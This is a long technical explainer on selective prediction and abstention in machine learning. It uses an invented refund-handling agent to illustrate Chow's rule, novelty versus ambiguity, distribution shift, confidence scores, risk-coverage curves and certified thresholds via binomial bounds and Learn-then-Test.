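# Knowing when not to act: selective prediction, deferral and conformal guarantees under novel conditions

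## What it means for a system to abstain, and what counts as a novel case

Selective prediction is the branch of machine learning that studies systems that can answer some cases and abstain on others. A system abstains when it gives no answer, or takes no action, on a case. It may stop, ask a question or hand the case to someone else. Engineers want this ability wherever a wrong answer does more harm than a slow one, as in medical diagnosis.

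In an invented example, a company's AI agent decides 10,000 refund requests a week. A wrong decision on an ordinary request costs the company $100, and referring a request to staff costs $5. About 10 requests a week are of a kind nobody has seen before, and if the agent acts on one of those, it costs the company $2,000. Getting all 10 wrong would add only 0.1 percentage points to the agent's error rate, but it would cost $20,000 a week, as much as 200 ordinary mistakes. Staff could review those 10 for $50 if the agent could identify them, whereas sending every request to staff would cost $50,000.

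### A predictor and a rule for using it

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system as a predictor, which produces an answer for every case, paired with a rejector, which determines whether that answer is released. The pair is a selective predictor. In the refund agent, the predictor chooses "pay" or "refuse". The rejector computes a risk score, a number meant to be high when the choice is likely to be wrong, and releases the decision only if the score is at or below a threshold. The ten invented requests below are sorted by score, with the threshold at 0.20.

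| Request | Risk score | Agent's choice | Right choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | pay | pay | answers, correct |
| B | 0.02 | refuse | refuse | answers, correct |
| C | 0.03 | pay | pay | answers, correct |
| D | 0.04 | pay | refuse | answers, wrong |
| E | 0.06 | refuse | refuse | answers, correct |
| F | 0.08 | pay | pay | answers, correct |
| G | 0.15 | refuse | refuse | answers, correct |
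| H | 0.22 | pay | pay | abstains |
| I | 0.35 | pay | refuse | abstains |
| J | 0.45 | refuse | pay | abstains |

The answer rate is the share of cases the system answers, in this example 7 of 10, or 70%. The selective risk is the error rate among those answered cases, 1 of 7, or about 14%. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a paper on language models that choose from a list of options, defines it as R(τ) = Pr[ŷ(x) ≠ y | r(x) ≤ τ], the probability that the chosen option ŷ differs from the correct one y, given that the risk score r of the case x does not exceed the threshold τ. An agent that answered all ten cases would be wrong on three, so abstaining cuts the error rate by more than half. It also produces one false alarm, request H, where the agent asks for help on a case it would have got right.

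A stricter threshold does not always help. At 0.05 the agent answers only the four requests A to D and gets D wrong, a selective risk of 25%. Because D has a low score, any threshold that excludes it also excludes most of the correct decisions.

Some errors also cost more than others. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) defines selective risk for any measure of loss as the expected loss from answered cases divided by the answer rate. The error rate is 14% whether D is an ordinary request or one of the week's 10 strange ones, but the average loss per answer is about $14 if D is ordinary ($100 over seven answers) and about $286 if it is strange ($2,000 over seven).

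Researchers in selective prediction call the answer rate "coverage", but in conformal prediction the same word means the probability that a set of labels contains the correct one. Using "answer rate" for the first quantity and "coverage" only for the second avoids confusion.

The idea of a reject option is almost as old as machine classification. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, trace it to two papers by C. K. Chow, published in 1957 and 1970, which worked out the best rule for rejecting cases and how the rejection rate trades against the error rate. Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels built to contain the right one with a chosen probability, dates from the late 1990s and the work of Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators. Work on learning to defer began around 2018. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017),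 in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that rejected cases usually go to a person who also makes mistakes, and they gave the name "learning to defer" to training a model to account for those mistakes.

### Calibration data and exchangeability

To choose a threshold, the company needs calibration data, which are past requests that the engineers kept out of training and whose right answers are known. It can run the agent on these requests and count its errors at different thresholds. Using those counts to draw conclusions about next week's requests requires an assumption about how the past and new requests are related. The usual assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability.

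Suppose an urn holds six balls, numbered 1 to 6, and we draw three times, noting the number and putting the ball back after each draw. The probability of drawing 3, then 1, then 6 is 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/216. The probability of drawing 6, then 3, then 1 is the same, because only the order of the factors changes. Shafer and Vovk (2007) give this argument in general form in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*. When draws are independent and come from one source, their joint probability is a product of terms from a single distribution, so reordering the draws doesn't change it.

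The assumption doesn't require independence. If we draw balls without replacement, each draw affects the next, but the sequences 3, 1, 6 and 6, 3, 1 are still equally likely, each now with probability 1/6 × 1/5 × 1/4, or 1/120. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) say that, once the values are known, their order is a random shuffle. If we draw five balls, the last is therefore the highest with probability exactly 1/5. The same counting applies to risk scores. Given 99 calibration scores and one new score, with no ties, the new score is the highest with probability 1/100. Conformal guarantees rest on this counting, which doesn't require knowing the distribution of the scores.

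A trend breaks exchangeability. Suppose that after every draw we replace the lowest ball with one numbered just above the current highest. The first draw comes from balls 1 to 6 and the tenth from balls 10 to 15. Order now matters, because a sequence of ten draws can end in 12 but can't begin with it. The latest draw is also far more likely to be the highest so far than it would be without the trend. Similarly, if refund claims grow a little larger each month, and the risk score grows with the sum claimed, the newest request will outrank all 99 calibration cases more often than one time in a hundred.

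A system can also miss novel cases when exchangeability holds exactly. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests has always been strange, and the company calibrates on 1,000 past requests drawn at random. The chance that this sample contains no strange requests is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. A guarantee about the average error rate would still hold, but it would be a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over all cases and not for each kind of case. The agent could get every strange request wrong without violating it.

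### Ambiguity and novelty

A system may abstain because a case is ambiguous or because it is novel. An ambiguous case is familiar, but its answer is uncertain. For example, a customer writes that a parcel never arrived, while the courier's records show a delivery. The agent's calibration data contain thousands of such disputes, and about half of them deserved payment. A novel case is of a kind the calibration data do not represent, such as a reseller's request for refunds on forty orders in one message when the data contain only requests about single orders.

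More data resolves novelty, at least for the kind of case collected, but it often does not resolve ambiguity. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that the recorded facts may not determine the answer, as in the parcel dispute, or the model may be too simple to express the true rule, however many examples it gets. Novel cases have more varied origins, including gaps in the training set, inputs designed to deceive the model, broken sensors and gradual drift.

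The distinction between novelty and ambiguity affects how engineers build the rejector. A filter placed before the predictor uses only the input, and Hendrickx and colleagues note that engineers typically use this design only to detect novelty. A rejector that uses the predictor's output can also detect ambiguity, but its decisions are only as reliable as the confidence score it receives.

Many systems use that one confidence figure for both jobs, and the evidence against doing so is strong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates uncertainty about which label is right from uncertainty about whether the case belongs to the training distribution. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs may label an aeroplane with high confidence, because it has learned only the features that separate cats from dogs. In tests on models trained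 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ordinary ImageNet pictures to which several labels applied received high uncertainty scores even though they were familiar. Thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, over 60% of unfamiliar ones. With a text model that had 96% accuracy on its own task, more than nine in ten examples from two other datasets passed as familiar. One of those datasets poses the same task as the training data, so the model may have answered many of its examples correctly. An unfamiliar case does not always lead to a wrong answer, so an agent that abstained on everything unfamiliar would often abstain when it could have answered correctly.

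*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports how this affects abstention in models of satellite imagery. On clean images, predictions made with more confidence were more likely to be correct. As the researchers degraded the images, the gain in accuracy from dropping the least confident 10% of predictions shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident models it turned negative. The reseller's message could mislead the agent in much the same way, though refund requests are very different from satellite images. The receipts are in order and every purchase falls within the return period. Each feature that separates "pay" from "refuse" in the old data points to "pay", and the risk score is 0.04, like that of request D.

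### How the requests can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the process that produced the calibration data and the process that produces new cases. The refund agent could encounter at least five forms of it.

| Change | What differs from the calibration data | Invented refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Which kinds of input arrive; the right answer to each stays the same | After a shoe sale, requests about wrong sizes triple |
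| Label shift | How frequent each right answer is; the inputs that go with each answer stay the same | A wave of fraud raises the share of requests the agent should refuse from 10% to 30%, with the fraudsters using their old stories |
| Changed rule | The right answer to the same input | The company cuts its return period from 60 days to 30 |
| New class | A right answer appears that no earlier case had | A battery recall begins, and the company adds "replace and collect" to the agent's options |
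| Missing option | The right answer is not on the agent's list | A thief in control of a customer's account asks for a refund; the agent can pay or refuse, but staff should lock the account |

Covariate shift and label shift are easy to confuse, because the shoe sale may also change the share of requests that deserve payment. They differ in what stays fixed. After the sale, a wrong-size request deserves the same answer as before. Under the fraud wave, honest and dishonest requests each look as they always did, but a doubtful request is now more likely to deserve refusal. The share of all requests that deserve refusal rises from 10% to 30%, so the odds of "refuse" against "pay" rise from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of almost four. By Bayes' rule, a request that deserved refusal one time in five now deserves it about half the time, even with the same wording. Such shifts can also come from the way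 people assemble data. *Available Guardrails* (2026) notes that in CLINC, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant, 6.25% of the evaluation pool falls outside the assistant's scope, compared with 18.18% of the official test mixture.

A changed rule, known as concept shift, is harder to handle. A request on day 45 reads exactly as it did last month but now needs the opposite answer. *Available Guardrails* points out that when the mix of inputs stays the same, comparing old inputs with new ones gives no basis for a correction. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type of shift for any system that learns from examples, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between input and answer. Someone has to tell the agent that the rule has changed or supply newly labelled cases.

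The last two rows differ in whether the agent can choose the correct answer. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) defines a novel class as one present in the new data and absent from the training data. In the battery recall, the agent can select the new answer but has no examples of it to learn from. In the hijacked account case, the correct answer is not among the agent's options, so every response is an error unless it can abstain. The set-up in *SHIFT-JEV*, like most in the field, assumes that the correct answer is one of the listed options. A model's probabilities over that list add up to one even when the correct answer is missing, so "refuse" may get a probability of 95% merely because "pay" looks worse.

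### New to the data, or new to the people in charge

The tools of selective prediction measure novelty against data, whereas people responsible for a system often call a situation novel when they did not foresee it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) separate the two meanings using the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which the designers specified the system. Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain, while a rare European sign with only a handful of training images lies inside it but may still be unfamiliar to the model. Other signs were in the training data, but the model failed to learn them.

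The refund company's staff handbook might cover claims by the executor of a dead customer's estate. If no such claim came in while the company gathered its data, the first one is novel to the agent even though management foresaw it. Management can also overlook a kind of case that is familiar to the agent. Some customers buy a dress, wear it to a wedding and return it with the tag still on. Clerks have always paid, so the calibration data contain hundreds of these requests with "pay" as the right answer, but nobody in charge has ever considered whether that should be the policy. A novelty score may flag the executor's claim, but nothing about the dress returns would make it flag them, because they match the data exactly. The company will learn of them only when someone reads the agent's decisions.

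## Pricing mistakes and choosing the score that triggers abstention

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong decision by the refund agent costs the company $100, and asking a member of staff costs $5. If the agent's best decision on a request has probability p of being wrong, acting on it costs $100 × p on average. Acting is cheaper than asking when p is below 5%, so the agent should act only when it is at least 95% confident. This is Chow's rule. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives its general form, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, and abstain if abstaining would cost less.

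The general form matters when some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose a wrong payment costs the invented company $100, but a wrong refusal costs only $40 because the customer complains and eventually gets the money. If the agent acts only when the expected cost of a mistake is at most $5, it can refuse a claim at 87.5% confidence, since a 12.5% chance of losing $40 comes to $5, but it needs 95% confidence to pay one.

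The calculation assumes that staff are always right and that p is accurate. If the risk scores of the ten invented requests in the previous section were true probabilities of error, requests E, F and G, with scores of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.15, should go to staff, because acting on all three would cost $29 on average, while asking staff would cost $15. The agent happened to get all three right, so a threshold of 0.20 costs $115 on those ten requests and a threshold of 0.05 costs $130, but ten requests are far too few to choose a threshold by results.

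### Confidence targets for language models

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, propose the same rule as a way of marking tests. Each question would state a confidence target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p exceeds t. At t = 0.95 the penalty is 19 points. The refund costs give the same number: compared with asking, a correct decision saves $5 and a wrong one loses $95, and 95/5 is 19. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

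Most existing tests in effect set t at zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Always answering would be the right policy for the refund company only if asking cost $100, as much as a mistake.

Printing the target in the question is better than applying a hidden penalty, because a hidden penalty fixes one threshold. A model tuned to that threshold will answer too often or too rarely for anyone who weighs errors differently. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) makes this point about training. If a wrong answer loses λ points in training and a right one earns 1, the model learns to answer only when its confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ). One earlier method, TruthRL, uses λ =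 1 and so teaches a threshold of 50%. Another trains a separate model for each value of λ.

Models also have abstention thresholds that nobody chose. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured how often Gemma 27B, a Google model with public weights, abstained when its instructions included no threshold. At about 39% confidence, the model was as likely to abstain as to answer. That threshold would be right if asking for help cost $61 for every $100 lost on a mistake, about twelve times the price in the refund example.

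### Fixing the error rate or the answer rate instead

Chow's rule requires measuring the losses from errors and abstentions on the same scale, which a hospital may be unable to do for a missed tumour and an hour of a radiologist's time. Franc and colleagues analyse two alternatives that don't require assigning a loss to abstention. A bounded-risk rule maximises the share of cases answered while keeping the selective risk under a limit. A bounded-abstention rule minimises the selective risk while keeping the share of cases answered above a minimum, which suits an organisation with a fixed number of reviewers.

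All three rules lead to a threshold on the expected loss from acting or, where all mistakes are equally bad, on the probability of error. If a rule answers a request with an 8% chance of error and refers another with a 3% chance, swapping the two lowers the selective risk without changing the answer rate, so the rule was not the best available. The best rule must answer cases in order of their probability of error, lowest first, up to some cutoff, and the three rules differ only in where they set that cutoff.

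That can still make a large difference. In an example without novel requests, 8,000 of the week's 10,000 requests might each carry a 1% chance of error, and the other 2,000 a 6% chance.

| Rule | Requests the agent answers | Selective risk | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | The 8,000 safer ones | 1% | $18,000 |
| Selective risk of at most 2% | All 10,000 | 2% | $20,000 |
| Answer rate of at least 90% | The 8,000 safer ones and a random half of the rest | 1.6% | $19,000 |

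A 2% limit on the average risk lets the agent answer individual requests with a 6% risk, because safer requests bring the average down. The last row includes a random half because, when many cases fall exactly at the threshold, the optimal rule may have to choose among them at random to meet its target.

The rules also behave differently when the mix of requests changes. If the riskier group doubles to 4,000 and the safer one shrinks to 6,000, Chow's threshold stays at 5%. Under the 2% limit, the agent may now answer only 1,500 of the riskier requests, and the engineers will know this only if they notice that the mix has changed. This is a good reason to prefer Chow's rule if one can put even a rough price on asking.

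### Scores that stand in for the probability of error

Engineers can't observe the true probability of error on a single request, so they use a score instead. For the bounded rules, the score only has to rank cases correctly. Franc and colleagues call a score proper if it ranks cases in the same order as their expected loss. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) derives the same ordering from hypothesis testing, by comparing how common a case is among those the model gets right with how common it is among those the model gets wrong.

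Chow's rule also requires calibration, meaning that about 5% of the requests with a score of 0.05 should turn out to be errors. Calibration doesn't help without ranking, because an agent that assigned every request its overall error rate would be perfectly calibrated but unable to choose which requests to refer. Recalibrating a score doesn't correct how it ranks requests, which is why, according to Rabanser, calibration alone can't close the gap to an ideal selective predictor.

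The scores that need the least computation come straight from the model's probabilities over its options. They are the top probability, the margin between the top two, and entropy, which is lowest when all the probability falls on one option and highest when it is spread evenly. All three rank cases identically when there are two options, but their rankings can differ once the agent has a third, such as "replace and collect", as these invented requests show.

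| Request | Pay | Refuse | Replace | Probability of error | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| L | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| M | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

K is the safest of the three to act on, but margin ranks L as safest, and entropy ranks M as safest even though M is the most likely to be a mistake. If all mistakes are equally bad and the probabilities are accurate, the correct score is one minus the top probability. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) makes this point against entropy in particular.

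Language models that write free text have no short list of options to score, so a common measure of confidence is the average log-probability of the words in the answer. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) found that this score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86, even in a model with only a billion parameters. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An AUROC in that range is useful, but it leaves many confident errors above any threshold.

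Disagreement between answers is another signal that a model may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different dates, all wrong. Comparing the answers would have shown that the model was guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) explains that a measure called semantic entropy first groups samples by meaning, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Engineers can also compare several separately trained models. Rabanser's method uses less computation by comparing versions of one model saved during a single training run. None of these methods catches an error that every sample or model repeats, such as a popular misconception in the training text.

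Another option is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026) does this for forecasts of business and tourism data. The second model uses only the recent shape of a series, such as its trend and seasonality, to estimate how large the coming error will be relative to others in that series. On later stretches of the series it was trained on, its ranking of errors correlated with the true ranking at 0.71 to 0.90. The ranking got worse on unfamiliar collections of series, but largely recovered after further training on 30% of the new collection's forecasts. An error predictor can therefore become less reliable under novel conditions, just as the forecasting model can, because both are trained only on past cases.

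### The risk-coverage curve

To compare scores, researchers rank labelled test cases from safest to riskiest by each score and calculate the selective risk at each answer rate. They plot the results as a risk-coverage curve, where coverage is another name for the answer rate. For the ten invented requests A to J, the selective risk is zero while the agent answers only A, B and C. It rises to 25% when the agent also answers D, falls gradually to 12.5% at H, and ends at 30% when the agent answers everything.

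The area under the curve is the average of the ten selective risks, here 0.141. A perfect order, with the seven correct decisions first, would score 0.065, and a random order would average 0.30, the agent's overall error rate. The area has to be compared with these values because a more accurate predictor has a smaller area even if its score is useless. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) therefore rescales the area so that the optimal order gets 0 and a random one gets 1. With the perfect order as the optimum, the refund agent gets 0.32, and request D accounts for most of that.

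The curve describes only the cases used to compute it. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports that, on tissue images that differed from the training images, accuracy fell as the system used one score based on several models to reject more of the cases it rated most uncertain. A company that tested that score only on familiar images would have had no warning of this. The area under the curve also averages over every answer rate, but a deployed system runs at only one, so for the refund agent the part of the curve near its chosen threshold matters more than the total area.

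### Why confidence can be high on a novel case

A better confidence score does not solve the problem of novelty. In the battery recall example, suppose the agent has a perfect model of the old data, in which the right answer was always "pay" or "refuse". For an ordinary request, the right answer is "pay" with probability 99%. For a recall request, it is "replace and collect" with probability 90%, "pay" with probability 9.9% and "refuse" with probability 0.1%. The model gives probability only to "pay" and "refuse", and splits it 99 to 1 for both requests. It is therefore 99% confident in "pay" in both cases, but on the recall request that answer is wrong about 90% of the time.

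Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023). Any confidence threshold will give the wrong decision for some probabilities of the missing answer, because the model's confidence carries no information about that answer.

Measuring disagreement between models does not solve this problem either. As ordinary training data accumulate, the models converge on the same answers, even on inputs unlike anything they have seen. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, using a method that tracks uncertainty about the classifier's parameters. With more training data, the classifier became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

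Paplhám and colleagues explain that detecting novelty and predicting errors require different scores. The best score for predicting errors is the expected loss on the case, while the best score for detecting novelty is a likelihood ratio, which compares how often such an input occurs among novel and known cases and does not depend on the right answer. They tested fourteen methods on photographs, each labelled by about fifty people. The methods' ranking at selective prediction closely matched their ranking at estimating regret, the error that a better model could have avoided (correlation 0.96). Their ranking at detecting novelty was almost unrelated to the regret ranking (correlation 0.18 for novel images similar to the known ones and 0.04 for very different ones). A good result on a novelty benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a score will catch errors.

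### A rule for error and novelty together

What should the agent do if a request may be an ordinary one that it will get wrong, or may be novel? Let r be the expected cost of acting if the request is ordinary, and q the probability that it is novel. Acting costs (1 − q) × r + q × $2,000 on average, and asking costs $5 either way. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, prove that the optimal rule has this form, which for the refund agent means asking whenever

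r + ($2,000 − $5) × q/(1 − q) > $5.

The fraction q/(1 − q) is the odds that the request is novel. By Bayes' rule, it equals the odds before anyone reads the request, here 10 to 9,990, times the likelihood ratio. Narasimhan and colleagues derive the same rule independently. If novel cases never occur, the rule reduces to Chow's rule.

At 99% confidence r is $1, so asking becomes cheaper once $1,995 times the odds of novelty exceeds $4, which happens when the chance of novelty passes about 1 in 500.

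| Confidence if the request is ordinary | Ask if the chance of novelty exceeds | Likelihood ratio at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 400 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 1 in 500 | 2 |
| 97% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 96% | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows that, because novel requests are so expensive, the agent should refer a request even at 99% confidence if its features are only twice as common among novel requests as among ordinary ones. At a likelihood ratio of 1, the features are equally common in both groups, and the agent needs 97% confidence to act. The ten novel requests a week therefore raise the required confidence from 95% to 97% even for a company that cannot recognise them. The reseller's message from the previous section had a risk score of 0.04, so under Chow's rule the agent pays. Under the two-part rule, it pays only if the message is less than half as typical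 of novel requests as of ordinary ones, which is very unlikely for a message covering forty refunds.

A weighted sum of the likelihood ratio and the probability of error remains the optimal score when the designer sets limits on how often the system answers, instead of assigning penalties to its mistakes. Franc and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data whose probabilities they knew exactly. They required the system to answer at least 70% of known cases and at most 20% of novel ones. Using the likelihood ratio alone, the system met both limits and got 15.7% of the known cases it answered wrong. Using the probability of error alone, it could not meet both limits at any threshold. Using a weighted sum of the two, it met both limits and got 13.3% wrong.

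On real images the gain is smaller. For a classifier of ten kinds of object that answered 80% of familiar images, combining the top probability with the distance to the nearest training examples gave an error rate of 0.652%, against 0.665% for distance alone and 0.676% for top probability alone. The combination kept both the distance score's better novelty detection and the top probability's better error detection.

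### Estimating a ratio for cases nobody has seen

Computing the likelihood ratio requires the probability of the request among novel cases. By definition, the company has no sample of those cases, so every practical method uses a guess for that probability.

One option is to assume that novel cases are spread evenly. The ratio then depends only on how rare the request is among known ones, so the agent can refer whatever is rare enough. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that this is optimal if novel cases really are uniform in the space where rarity is measured. That is a strong assumption, and it depends on the units, since claims spread evenly in dollars are not spread evenly in the logarithm of dollars. It can fail, as in an example from Li and colleagues where known values follow a bell curve around 0 and novel ones follow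 a bell curve of the same width around 2. The values 3 and −3 are equally rare among known cases, so a score based on rarity treats them alike, but 3 is about 55 times as likely under the novel curve as under the known one, while −3 is about 3,000 times less likely.

Distance from the training examples, measured in the features the model has learned, is a similar guess. It fails when the model hasn't learned the features that distinguish new inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped with those for cats, and the distance score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. With larger models, keeping only the features most useful for this separation raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but choosing them required examples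 of the novel images.

Engineers can also collect stand-ins for novel cases and train a classifier to tell them from known ones. The classifier's odds estimate the likelihood ratio without a separate model of either group. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses this method to find unfamiliar regions in images. How well the method works depends on the stand-ins. In a test by Li and colleagues, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the stand-ins were cups and skyscrapers. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as novel but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

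Narasimhan and colleagues tested two ways of filling in the two-part rule. The first substitutes an existing novelty score for the ratio. With a classifier trained on ImageNet, one such score beat confidence alone on five of eight sets of novel images, while another did worse on all eight. The right formula with a poor novelty score can therefore be worse than ignoring novelty. A company without novel cases to test on may not know whether its score helps or hurts.

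Their second method trains a classifier to separate the old data from unlabelled live traffic, which contains some novel cases. It often did best when the novel images in the traffic came from the same source as those in the test, and often did worse than the simpler method when they did not. In these experiments, novel images made up 10% or 90% of the traffic. At the refund company, 0.1% of requests are novel, and a classifier trained to separate this week's requests from last year's would mostly pick up ordinary changes, such as those caused by a shoe sale.

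## Setting a threshold with a certified error rate

Once the agent has a score, the company still has to choose a threshold. An obvious method is to try many on the calibration data and keep the most permissive one whose selective risk meets the target. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, use this method as a baseline and warn that it has no guarantee and can miss the target when the calibration set is small. The error count at each threshold depends partly on chance. If the agent's true selective risk at some threshold is 8%, it has an 18% chance of making five or fewer errors on 100 calibration answers and appearing to meet a 5% target. The more thresholds the company tries, the more likely it is to find one that appears to meet the target by chance.

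*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) accepts a threshold only if every stricter threshold also meets the target on the calibration data, which rules out isolated thresholds that meet it by luck. With a target of 15% on the ten invented requests A to J, the obvious method answers A to H, with one error in eight. The corrected method stops at C, because the fourth answer is wrong and raises the error rate to 25%. But three correct answers are still weak evidence, since an agent that is wrong 30% of the time gets three in a row right about a third of the time. The company also needs a margin that reflects how many answers it has checked.

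### How many answers a target requires

The exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, supplies that margin. Suppose the agent answers n calibration cases at a fixed threshold and gets k wrong. If its true error rate were b, the probability of k or fewer errors would be

Σ C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j), summed over j from 0 to k.

The bound is the value of b at which this probability falls to δ, the chance of failure the company will tolerate. For 90% confidence, δ is 10%. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes this as the tightest possible bound for the setting. The bound assumes independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

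With no errors the formula reduces to (1 − b)^n = δ, which gives the sample sizes directly.

| Error rate to certify | Answers needed at 90% confidence, no errors | At 90% confidence, one error | At 99% confidence, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 77 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 388 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 3,889 | 4,603 |

To certify a target error rate at 90% confidence, the number of error-free answers needed is roughly 2.3 divided by the target. Cases on which the agent abstains don't count, so an agent that answers one request in five needs about 11,500 labelled requests to certify an error rate of 0.1%.

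### Searching for a threshold

These sample sizes apply to a single threshold chosen in advance. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, selection with guaranteed risk, searches for one:

1. Sort the m calibration cases by confidence.
2. Place the threshold at the middle case and count the errors among the cases at or above it.
3. Compute the exact binomial bound, using δ divided by the number of steps in the search, which is log₂ m rounded up.
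4. If the bound is below the target, try a more permissive threshold, halfway through the remaining range. Otherwise try a stricter one.
5. After the last step, return the last threshold tried and its bound.

With 1,000 calibration cases, the search takes ten steps. For 90% confidence overall, each step needs 99% confidence, which doubles the number of error-free answers required for a 5% error target from 45 to 90.

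Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, with a classifier that got about 6.5% of images wrong. They used about 5,000 images to set the threshold and about 5,000 to test it, and set the confidence level at 99.9%. With a target error rate of 1%, the classifier answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96% and got 4.9% of those wrong.

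The binary search is the weakness. Selective risk can rise and fall as the threshold loosens, as it does on requests A to J. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that the search may then fail to find a threshold that meets the target. Each step also depends on earlier results from the same data, which makes the division of δ harder to justify when the risk goes up and down.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids both problems by fixing the list of thresholds beforehand. For each threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the selective risk is above the target, and rejects it if the exact binomial bound is at or below the target. The simplest way to allow for many tests is a Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 1,000 thresholds, certifying a selective risk of 5% at 90% confidence then takes 180 error-free answers, compared with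 45 for a single threshold.

Fixed-sequence testing doesn't need that correction. The engineers order the thresholds from strict to permissive without looking at the calibration data, test each one at the full δ, and stop at the first failure. The procedure can certify a threshold whose true selective risk is above the target only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test. The chance of that is at most δ, however many thresholds follow.

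In this invented run, the target is 5% and the confidence 90%.

| Threshold | Answers | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 60 | 0 | 0% | 3.8% | pass |
| 0.04 | 120 | 1 | 0.8% | 3.2% | pass |
| 0.06 | 200 | 5 | 2.5% | 4.6% | pass |
| 0.08 | 260 | 9 | 3.5% | 5.4% | fail, stop |
| 0.10 | 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 4.4% | not tested |
| 0.15 | 500 | 24 | 4.8% | 6.3% | not tested |

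The company deploys the threshold of 0.06. The obvious method would have given 0.15, where the observed rate of 4.8% leaves no margin for sampling error. A Bonferroni correction over the six thresholds would have certified only 0.04.

Stopping early can also exclude a threshold that would have passed on its own, as it did with 0.10 in this run. A sequence that starts at a threshold answering fewer than 45 calibration cases certifies nothing, because that threshold fails even with no errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore allow several starting points and divide δ among them. Another option is to choose the threshold on one part of the data and certify it once, at the full δ, on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) compares this option with Bonferroni. Fixed-sequence testing works best when risk only rises as the threshold loosens.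 *HyPAC* (2026) relies on that property to divide annotation work between language models and people without a Bonferroni correction.

### Why rare disasters are so hard to certify

For the refund company, even a certified error rate of 0.1% would be a weak safeguard, because it would still allow mistakes on all ten of the week's novel requests. To certify at most one such disaster a year, the company would need about 1.2 million answers without one, which is more than two years of requests. A single disaster in the sample would raise that number to about two million.

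The company could certify a bound on its average loss in dollars instead of its error rate, but it would still need many cases. The Learn-then-Test method accepts any loss between 0 and 1, so the company could express each loss as a fraction of $2,000. An average loss of $5 per answer is then 0.0025, and certifying it takes 920 answers with no loss.

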